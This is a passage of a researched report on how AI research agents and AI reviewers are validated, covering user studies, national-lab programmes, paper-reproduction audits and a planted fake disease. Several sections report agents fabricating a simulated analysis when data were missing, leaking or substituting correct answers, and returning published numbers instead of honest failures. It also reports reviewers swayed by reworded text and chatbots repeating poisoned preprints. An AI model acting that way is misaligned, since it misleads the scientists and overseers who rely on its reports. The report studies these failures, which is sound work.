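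The reviewer wrote 400 messages during these sessions. Hugie and colleagues recorded 18 moments when a participant consulted it, and in 13 of them the participant only glanced at it. The people who inspected results least closely also expected the most help from such an agent (a rank correlation of −0.83). Ten participants are too few to explain this pattern, but it would be worrying if enthusiasts are the first to adopt such a product. The study shows in detail how biologists check the product, but it did not check whether the analyses were correct, so it provides no estimate of the error rate.

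### Other shared systems

Outside scientists have also tested Google's Co-Scientist, and their laboratory tests of its hypotheses are stronger evidence than an interview. But José Penadés and Gary Peltz, who supplied two of the best-known tests, also co-wrote Google's *Nature* paper on the system. Google DeepMind now gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its hypotheses in the laboratory. This pays for experiments that might not happen otherwise, but Google DeepMind still helps decide which ones happen. However, the published studies do include drugs that failed.

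On 28 February 2025, the US national laboratories tried a much larger format, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Staff at nine laboratories spent the day testing OpenAI and Anthropic models on problems from their own fields, judging the answers and sending feedback to the companies. A thousand specialists can cover far more of science than one company's testers. However, their ratings are hard to compare when they bring different problems, and one day is too short to find out whether a plausible suggestion works. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the event that same day, before there were results. A public count of right and wrong answers would have been more useful than the number of participants.

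The Genesis Mission is a permanent version of this on a much larger scale. It is a US government programme, launched by executive order in November 2025, that connects AI models with the Department of Energy's supercomputers, data and 17 national laboratories. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anthropic among the partners. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the Department made 278 awards in July 2026 to teams from 342 institutions. The teams will get access to a shared platform where users can pick a model and start without waiting for procurement. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the first year's total had reached 297 projects by October.

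Testing has been part of the programme from the start, but much of it concerns security, which does not ensure that the platform's scientific answers are correct. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams use AI to attack the platform and then repair the weaknesses they find. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* mentions planned working groups of members, including one on developing and validating models. That group could fill this gap. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that organisations contributing models to the mission's open-weight project must document how they developed their evaluation methods.

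| Tests | Who chose the testers | What they examined | Failures published | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users of Claude Science | Anthropic | Usefulness, speed and errors they noticed | A few, in interviews | Anthropic provided early access |
| Hugie and colleagues' study of Claude Science | The researchers, partly through existing collaborations | How biologists check the agent | Yes, as individual episodes | Public and university grants |
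| Co-Scientist | Largely Google | Whether hypotheses survive experiments or match unpublished findings | Yes, within the published studies | Google, for access and some experiments |
| AI Jam | The national laboratories | Scientists' judgments of answers to their own problems | None in the companies' announcements | Government for staff time, companies for the models |
| Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Progress on funded projects, and security | Too early to judge | Department of Energy |

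The Harvard–Heidelberg study is the only one not led by the platform's developer or owner, and it is also the smallest. The Department of Energy, which has its own reasons to want good news about Genesis, helped pay for it. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has had to answer reports, which he disputes, that his office is diverting research money to the mission.

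### The product, the workflow and the result

When someone says that scientists have validated an AI system, they could be making any of three claims. Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to find out whether immune cells gather around a certain kind of tumour.

Validating the product means measuring how often the agent is wrong across the kinds of work its developer sells it for. This requires many tasks with known answers, from many fields.

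Validating the workflow means testing whether this laboratory's procedure works on its own tissue, with its own microscope and staining. The laboratory could run the agent on 50 images in which experts have already outlined and labelled the cells, then compare the agent's results with theirs. It needs to repeat the test when it switches to a new batch of antibody or somebody changes the instructions.

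Validating the result means checking whether immune cells gather around these tumours. Even a workflow with an excellent record can fail on one set of samples, so someone has to look at the images, and the claim then needs replication in other patients.

A system's success in one laboratory doesn't show that it will work in another. If ten laboratories test a system and find it right 90% of the time on average, it could be right 95% of the time in nine of them and only 45% in the tenth, whose tissue is unusual. The tenth laboratory would be badly misled if it relied on the average. Similarly, even if Francis's group has confirmed every one of its results about brain tumours, a plant biologist can learn very little from that about how the system would perform on plants.

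### Who has to answer for it

Almost all formal validation duties apply to individual results and fall on the scientist. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors don't accept an AI system as an author and hold the human authors responsible for its contributions. The research charity Rosetrees (2026) tells researchers who use Claude Science to keep validating its outputs. Vendors also hold the scientist responsible. "You're signing it, not Elain," Rob Brown of Sapio Sciences told R&D World, referring to the agent in the company's laboratory software.

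This is partly right, because the scientist knows the specimen. One of the biologists in the Harvard–Heidelberg study could confirm a quality warning because they knew that an antibody had not worked, which no developer could have known. But a scientist who wants to publish has a reason to stop checking once the result looks good, and can't see what happened in other laboratories.

The duty is also vaguer than it sounds. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test set built from real laboratory workflows, describes an agent that was supposed to analyse proteins from raw mass spectrometry data. The agent noticed that the raw files were missing and built a simulated analysis from other tables. US rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that someone commits intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. If a scientist published the agent's numbers without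 checking how they were produced, an investigator would have to decide whether failing to check was reckless, and there is little precedent for how much a person must check when software did the work.

The developer has the best view of the product. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, more than any outsider could collect. But a session usually ends before anyone knows whether the experiment worked. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It wants to sell subscriptions, but it also has a commercial reason to find faults, because 79% of the scientists it interviewed named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI (Anthropic, *The Claude Science product guide*, 2026). Its formal duties are light. Regulators judge medical software largely by its intended use, so a product that is not for diagnosis probably falls outside most of their rules.

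Universities and institutes are in the best position to check workflows, because they can compare laboratories and often have statisticians on the staff. On most of Anthropic's plans for organisations, an administrator has to switch the app on, which would be a natural moment to require a test. American institutions that receive federal health research money have to investigate allegations of misconduct, but as a rule nobody obliges them to test research software. They may not even know what their staff use. In a survey of 150 bench scientists that R&D World cites, 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts. (Sapio, which ran the survey, sells an alternative.)

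A firmer rule is workable, since American clinical laboratories already follow one. Before reporting patients' results from a new test, they must verify its performance on their own premises, even if regulators have cleared the product. Research laboratories have no equivalent requirement. Requiring this verification for every exploratory plot would be excessive, but it would be reasonable for a workflow that will produce a laboratory's main findings for the next two years.

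Funders and journals know less about the work but have more power over it. A funder can refuse to pay for an untested workflow. The US National Institutes of Health already requires applicants to submit plans for sharing data, and could ask them to add a line on how they will test their agents. A journal could ask for the provenance record, much as Luo and colleagues want journals to ask for logs. Google DeepMind suggests "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. These would be easier to read than a full log, but the researchers would choose what to include. Journals also see a result late, and by then everyone involved would like it to be true.

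Independent evaluators have the best incentives but are in the weakest position, because they have no duty to evaluate anything and depend on others for money and access. In one pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic says it wanted them to be as independent as possible, but their contract gave the company review rights. Such access is valuable, but a company that grants it can decline to renew it.

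An author is responsible for a result, but nobody has a clear duty to validate the AI product or workflow behind it. For most laboratory equipment, custom settles who does what. A manufacturer certifies a balance, the laboratory checks it with standard weights, and the scientist is responsible for the weighing. There is no similar custom yet for AI agents.

### When twenty tests count as two

Wide use of a product does not necessarily validate it. If 20 laboratories have tried it and found it reliable, the strength of that evidence depends on whether their tests could have gone wrong in the same way.

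Suppose that n laboratories each estimate a product's error rate, and that each estimate is off by a random amount with variance σ². If these errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent tests would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of tests, by the same formula as for a panel of AI judges:

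m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.5, 20 tests count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent tests. A thousand tests would still count as just under two, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between laboratories. With r at 0.1, the 20 tests would count as about seven.

The formula assumes that every test is equally precise, that every pair of tests has the same correlation and that someone takes a plain average. Real laboratories don't quite meet any of these assumptions. For example, two cancer groups with the same microscope will have more in common than a cancer group and a soil chemist.

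It also describes estimates, but people often want to know whether anyone would notice a particular fault. Suppose each laboratory has a 50% chance of noticing it. If the 20 laboratories are independent, the chance that all miss it is about one in a million. Now suppose they all rely on the same built-in check half the time, which has a 50% chance of catching the fault, and look independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two laboratories is then 0.5, and the chance that all 20 miss the fault rises to about one in four.

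Measurements suggest that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as r in the formula. But it does suggest that a platform with several companies' models, like the one for Genesis, provides less independence than the number of models implies.

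Nobody seems to have measured r for laboratories that test the same research agent, and it must depend on what they compare the agent with. Tests in 20 laboratories share little except the product if each laboratory compares the agent's cell counts with counts its own experts made by eye, but they share almost everything if all the laboratories accept the reviewer's verdict. In the Harvard–Heidelberg sessions, the reviewer and the main agent ran on different models, both from Anthropic. Hugie and colleagues also used Claude to help combine their notes on how biologists work. This was harmless because people took the notes and went over the summary repeatedly, but it shows how easily a product can become part of its own evaluation.

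An organiser could estimate r by sending many laboratories the same data with planted errors and recording which errors each one misses. If they all miss the same ones, adding laboratories won't help much.

### After an update

A test also goes out of date when the developer changes the product. Claude Science uses whichever Claude models the subscriber's plan includes, and Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* says that a different model may handle some sensitive biology requests. At launch the app could use Opus 4.8. In the Harvard–Heidelberg study, six of the ten participants worked with Opus 5 and three with Opus 4.8. The tenth used both because minor service disruptions forced a switch.

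The provenance record helps with part of this, because anyone can rerun the saved code in the saved environment and should get the same figure, even if the model has since changed. But the agent's choices can still change. A participant's request to analyse the next image, for example, could lead a new model to choose a different method. One of the biologists saw this problem and asked about their remaining images, "will it do it exactly the same?" Saving the procedure as a fixed script is the safest solution, but it gives up the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

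Laboratories can also keep a set of solved cases and rerun it after every update, but a single laboratory will struggle to notice a moderate change. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 6%. A laboratory with 50 cases would expect three errors instead of one. But the old version would produce three or more errors about 8% of the time, so the laboratory couldn't be confident that anything had changed. If 20 laboratories pooled 1,000 different cases, they would expect 60 errors instead of 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

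### The same questions everywhere

Laboratories that use the same system may also choose the same problems. The best-known evidence is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Nature*, 2026), which used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller spread of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists working on related questions.

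This is some reason to worry, but it doesn't isolate the effect of research agents. The papers go back decades, and most of the AI in them is machine learning that a scientist applied to a data set. Agents that suggest what to study arrived only at the very end of the period. The study is also observational, so some of the narrowing may come from which scientists adopted AI. AI works best where data are plentiful, which made scientists who already worked on popular, data-rich topics more likely to adopt it.

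Agents could broaden or narrow the range of topics that scientists study. Francis got ideas he hadn't thought of, which broadened his own list. If a hundred other laboratories got the same ideas, the field would narrow, even though every scientist in it would feel more adventurous. Researchers could test this fairly by giving some laboratories access at random and comparing the spread of topics between the two groups a few years later. Anthropic plans to extend its subscriptions well beyond the first 10,000. If it has more applicants than places, allocating them by lottery would cost it almost nothing and would give researchers a comparison group.

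### Finding faults in common

There is still a good case for wide access. Google DeepMind argues that agents are fallible in ways that aren't obvious, so scientists everywhere need to use them to provide independent evaluations. Arithmetic supports this. If a fault spoils one analysis in 500, a laboratory that runs 50 analyses has less than a 10% chance of encountering it, but if 10,000 scientists run 50 analyses each, it will occur about 1,000 times.

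Somebody still has to notice it and report it. If users notice a tenth of the 1,000 cases and report a twentieth of those, the developer gets five reports, perhaps months apart. The replication button shows that early users can improve a product when the developer listens closely to them, but with thousands of users the developer needs an organised way to handle complaints.

Shared test sets are the cheapest option, and an evaluator can rerun them after every update, but their questions, data and reference answers have to be sound. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, re-examined 205 tasks from BixBench, a test of data analysis in biology. Some disagreements with the official answers were the agent's errors, but others came from vague questions, defective data, changes in software or databases, and reference solutions that didn't match the question. One question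 asked about differences "across all comparisons", which could mean those found in every comparison or in any of them.

Scoring rules can affect a model's rank as much as its scientific ability does. In *BixBench3* (2026), a successor with longer tasks, Claude Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it broke the rules for output files in three tasks, for example by renaming columns. Without those tasks it came second, with 0.455 against 0.458 for the leader. Following instructions is part of the job, but a biologist who saw only the ranking would underestimate the model's ability in biology. The automatic scores still tracked quality reasonably well. Expert ratings of 25 outputs had a rank correlation of 0.76 with them.

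Pooled failure reports would pick up faults that the designers of a test set hadn't thought of. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. A similar system for research agents could record the model version, the task, what went wrong and how the user found out. Claude Science already stores most of this with each file. The main obstacle is confidentiality, since scientists won't want to send unpublished work to a company that makes discoveries of its own. A public body or a scientific society would be a better choice to collect the reports. They would not yield an error rate, because nobody would know how many analyses went well, but evaluators could use them to decide what to test.

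To measure the error rate, independent specialists have to redo a random sample of real analyses that the developer didn't choose, and they can't use the same model to check them. This costs more than the other two. With a sample of 300, they could measure an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. If each analysis took a specialist ten hours at $150 an hour, the total would be $450,000, which is less than 0.2% of the $293 million the Department of Energy has set aside for the first Genesis teams.

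## AI systems as checkers: reproducing and reviewing papers

If agents produce papers faster than people can check them, perhaps other agents can do the checking. This is easiest to try in machine learning, because its experiments run on computers. In July 2026, SAI Labs, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published a review of the 168 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had chosen for talks. These "oral" papers were about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions.

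SAI's agents extracted the main claims from each paper, downloaded the supporting materials, reran experiments where they could and compared the results with the published ones. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of these, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the threshold for the 34 papers at 40% of claims and counts them out of 105 completed reruns. That threshold matches "more than two" only for a paper with exactly five claims. On either count, the agents failed to reproduce most of the claims in about two thirds of the papers.

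The agents reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper. This rose to 42–50% when SAI left out experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. These figures don't mean that most of the claims are false. Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code, and the agents ran into missing files, incomplete instructions and software that no longer worked. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

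Some problems were clearly the authors' fault. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of reliability scores from an AI judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

Agents reduce the labour needed to reproduce a paper but not the cost of computing. SAI estimates that a full rerun of one of these papers would cost a median of $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 papers and reach almost $2.2 million for one. Agents could save a larger share of the cost in economics, where reproductions are far cheaper and most of the money presumably pays for people's time.

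### Wrong paper, missing material or failing agent

A rerun can fail because the paper is wrong or leaves something out, or because the agent made a mistake, and SAI's totals combine all three.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish failures caused by missing material from failures caused by the agents. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and checked by hand what their authors had released. For each paper, they set in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get and how much computing it could use. Four agents, each running on a different model, attempted every paper once. When the code, data and trained model were all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code.

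Missing material evidently matters, but the 41% is more revealing because the agent failed on most of those papers even though they had everything it needed. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four models was among the strongest available, so a better one would probably succeed more often. Some failures may also be due to errors in the papers.

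A failed rerun by a weak agent is poor evidence against a paper. Suppose 10 papers in 100 are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the wrong ones. It will fail on about 53 sound papers and 10 wrong ones, so a failure raises the chance that a paper is wrong only from 10% to 16%. If the agent could reproduce 95% of the sound papers, the same failure would raise it to 69%. (The 10% is invented, and the example assumes that no materials are missing.)

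Agents can also wrongly conclude that a result is false. The company Hugging Face organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they covered 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. About half of the papers had at least one verified claim, which is a low bar because the average paper had 16 claims. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers rechecked every alleged falsification. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the organisers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

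Testing the agent first on papers that are known to reproduce would make its failures easier to interpret. The CORE-Bench test does this, and recent models score close to its maximum, though Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues caution that its accuracy score can miss problems such as agents taking shortcuts. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), the agent had to record evidence for every claim before it could finish. It matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*. Four papers are too few to establish a general success rate, and different runs divided the same paper into different targets. Still, the result suggests that some of the failures in larger studies come from how people set up the agents.

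### Twelve answers from one data set

When an AI agent fails to reproduce a published number, the paper isn't necessarily wrong, even if the agent is capable and has the right data. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce a 2022 astronomy paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper reported that the stars' spread around the centre had a scale of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (about 8,800 light years). Every run found the same concentration of stars, but none matched that number. When the agents applied the paper's stated selection rule, they got nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the original analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

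Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the method left open: which of three definitions of the sample to use, whether to exclude stars close to the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known error in the distance measurements. The team specified all 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2) in advance and ran each one. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one, at about 2.70, matched the paper's result.

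The correction concerns parallax, the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is roughly 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. The Gaia satellite's parallaxes are slightly too small, and Rix and colleagues gave a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds. That is enough to change the estimated distance of a star with a measured parallax of 0.105 milliarcseconds from 9.5 to 8.0 kiloparsecs.

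The agents had read the correction in the paper but did not realize that it affected the later calculation until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer would probably have applied it without being told.

An agent that had run only one of the other 11 analyses might have reported that the paper failed to reproduce, when the agent had only analysed the data differently. An agent that knew the target could have tried analyses until one gave 2.7. The range of results probably exaggerates how much room there is for reasonable disagreement, because six of the 12 analyses leave out a correction that the original paper mentions, and an astronomer might call that a mistake.

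Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* and found that 11 had at least one ambiguity that forced a reader to guess. This count is less certain because it depends on judgment and because some of the listed problems may come from faulty text extraction. For example, a particle count that appeared as "1,0243" may have been 1024³. The preprint also has placeholders where the names of the models, their settings and the number of runs should be.

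### Referees that only read

Many AI reviewers read a paper without looking at its code or data, which is much cheaper than running anything. In the twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Maier reports that it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were flawed, an objection from these referees would raise the chance of a flaw from 50% to only 52%, so an editor would learn almost nothing from it. Some of the repeated objections may still have been fair, since a weakness can remain serious after a paper discloses it.

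When the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

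The referees' criticisms became much more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A text-only review may therefore be a good source of tests, even if its verdict is nearly worthless. The agents were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, although a small study can easily miss a real one. Many agents also ran on related models, so their errors were correlated.

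These results fit the audit by Luo and colleagues, in which a model that saw only the paper detected problems about as well as chance. Text-only reviewers do better when the evidence of an error is in the paper itself. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and the best model found about a fifth of them. The best system in Litvak's later test did much better, but the errors in that test were planted and may be easier to spot.

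AI reviewers also tend to overrate papers written by AI. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI reviewers gave such papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another study they cite, the share of AI-written papers that an AI judge considered comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the model used as the judge. In a third, an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts, and 59% of the human reviews of those 10 identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

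This might be a bias towards AI-written papers, but an AI reviewer that scores all papers generously would produce the same gap. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer was also lenient with papers that a conference had rejected, so general leniency probably explains part of the gap. To measure any bias, researchers would have to give the same AI and human reviewers both AI-written and human-written papers of similar quality.

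Authors can influence AI reviewers without improving their work. Dong and colleagues describe a test of an AI assistant that assessed authors' answers to a conference checklist. Rewriting the explanations in those answers made the assistant's assessments more favourable, although the papers had not changed.

### Finding errors before submission

False alarms matter less when they go to the paper's author. A referee may need hours to find out whether an alleged error is real, but the author can often tell in minutes and hasn't been publicly accused of a mistake.

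In 2026, ICML authors could use Google's Paper Assistant Tool to check a full manuscript for mistakes. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the conference, 35% said the tool found errors in their manuscripts and 31% said its feedback led them to run more experiments before submitting. These are substantial benefits if the answers are accurate, though authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. The survey also can't measure how many errors the tool missed, since the authors had presumably missed them too.

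Published AI papers seem to contain plenty of errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to look for them. According to Qazinform, the average number of objective errors, such as wrong formulas or calculations, that the checker found in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some of this rise could come from longer papers or false alarms, so it doesn't show that authors have become more careless.

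The same approach can work on older literature. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he read the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database.

Many reviewers would like AI to do more of the work than the rules allow. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, ICML rejected 497 papers without review in 2026 because reviewers who had submitted them broke its rules on using language models.

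### Able engineers, few new ideas

Checking also involves deciding whether a result is new and worth having, and agents have been much less impressive at this. In a study by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, which AI as Normal Technology reported in July 2026, agents attempted the same questions as two unpublished papers. They read the literature, set up the computing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote their own papers without human help. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected the agents' versions, scoring them 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One of these researchers, Viet Nguyen, complained that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

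The agents reviewed their own drafts using another agent and several outside tools. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. They spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. The reviews found many of the right problems, so better criticism alone would probably not have been enough to fix the papers. AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

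The 936 studies support the same conclusion. Maier describes a comparison of 125 of them with 166 human papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the human papers, 90% contained a new method, phenomenon, test, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

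The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because conferences had already selected the human papers, and conferences tend to prefer new methods that beat old ones. A fairer comparison would include the human papers that conferences rejected. The experiment also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which is good for science but lowers the second figure.

In a blind comparison with 202 human preprints, AI judges rated the agents' papers 0.39 points lower for novelty on a 10-point scale and about two points higher for rigour. These scores are weak evidence, because the judges read only the text and all 21 text-only judges in the experiment had failed a simple test with scrambled words. The count of new methods is better evidence, though it is unfair.

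### Which checks to hand over

Dong and colleagues tried dividing the work of checking papers between people and AI agents at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors filled in a checklist for every table and figure in 36 papers, stating which command produced it, how closely a rerun should match and what outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result, a second agent reviewed its findings, and people had to approve every complaint before it went to the authors.

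The agent obtained fresh output for 48 of the 133 results and failed to do so for the other 85. But 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors. For example, a full experiment might have taken too long, or the authors might have disclosed that some data were private. A conference that treated every failed run as the authors' fault would have been wrong in 80% of cases.

Three of the 48 successful runs required action. Dong and colleagues use an invented example to show how a run can succeed and still need action. In it, a paper reports a root mean squared error of 0.80. The code runs without crashing but produces 0.64, because someone forgot to take the square root.

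The agents and reviewers raised 20 issues in total. All were closed after the authors supplied corrections, missing material or explanations, although some results still had not been fully reproduced. The authors had a strong reason to reply, since the conference would not publish a paper with an open issue.

Dong and colleagues later repeated the audit of the ten papers with issues, with and without the authors' checklist answers. The agent asked for action in 58% of its assessments when the checklists were completed and 72% when they were blank. We can't tell whether the answers prevented false alarms or led the agent to drop valid complaints, because we don't know which complaints were valid.

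On this evidence, journals and conferences can already let agents run released code, compare its output with the numbers in the paper, and search the code for leaked answers or steps the paper doesn't mention. Authors can use text-only tools to check their drafts for errors. People should still decide whether a failed run counts against a paper, which of several analyses is right, and whether the result matters. To make these decisions, they need access to the files, which the AI-led teams in the replication games didn't have.

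They also need a record that they can check without repeating all the work. Dong and colleagues keep the command and raw output of every attempt, along with any changes to the code. They record separately whether the code ran, what limited the check and whether the result matched, and they save the second agent's corrections next to the first agent's judgment. The astronomy case suggests also recording every analysis the agent tried and whether it had seen the published number before choosing which to use. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which agents that had the paper sometimes returned its numbers when missing materials made reproduction impossible, which a reader could not detect from the word "reproduced" alone.

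After looking at the failures, people should also check a random sample of the passes. Authors will object if an agent wrongly fails their result, as the mix-up over units shows, but they have little reason to complain about a mistaken pass.

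## Fabricated references and an invented disease: errors that enter the literature

When the checks on a paper fail, its errors enter the literature that other scientists and research agents read. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, traced how this happens by planting an error. She wanted to show her students where chatbots get their information, so in early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who spend too long looking at screens.

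### A disease nobody has had

The team mentioned bixonimania in blog posts in March, then in April and May put two papers on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. They left plenty of clues that the disease was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not skin diseases. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" who sat under blue light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light. It acknowledges funding from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". Three of its nine references have bixonimania in the title, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team invented the disease.

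Chatbots were repeating the claim by April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, so the chatbot had little information to use except the planted pages. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled out the likelier conditions.

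She designed the experiment to show how text gets into training data. But the word had been online for only a few weeks, and developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the first answers probably came from live web searches. Errors from searches are easier to correct, because a search stops finding a page soon after someone removes it, while a model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it until the developer replaces the model.

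In November 2024 the error reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. Their data don't depend on this claim, but it lends support to their finding that patients with severe dark circles spent 6.6 hours a day on screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. They don't say how they found the preprint, so we can't tell whether a chatbot was involved. This seems to be the only journal article identified so far that cites the preprints, although journalists have reported that scientists cited them.

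*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagree with it. *Nature* reported on the experiment a week later. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, almost two years after posting it. Its page, now headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the invented authors.

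Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation in a journal made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements. The chatbots were also easy to fool, because nothing else on the internet contradicted the planted pages. It would be much harder to convince a chatbot that measles is harmless. Research agents often work on questions that only a handful of papers address, so their situation is more like the bixonimania case.

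### Counting papers that don't exist

Most false references get into papers by accident. A language model can write a reference the way it writes any other text, producing a plausible title, sometimes with real authors, for a paper that does not exist.

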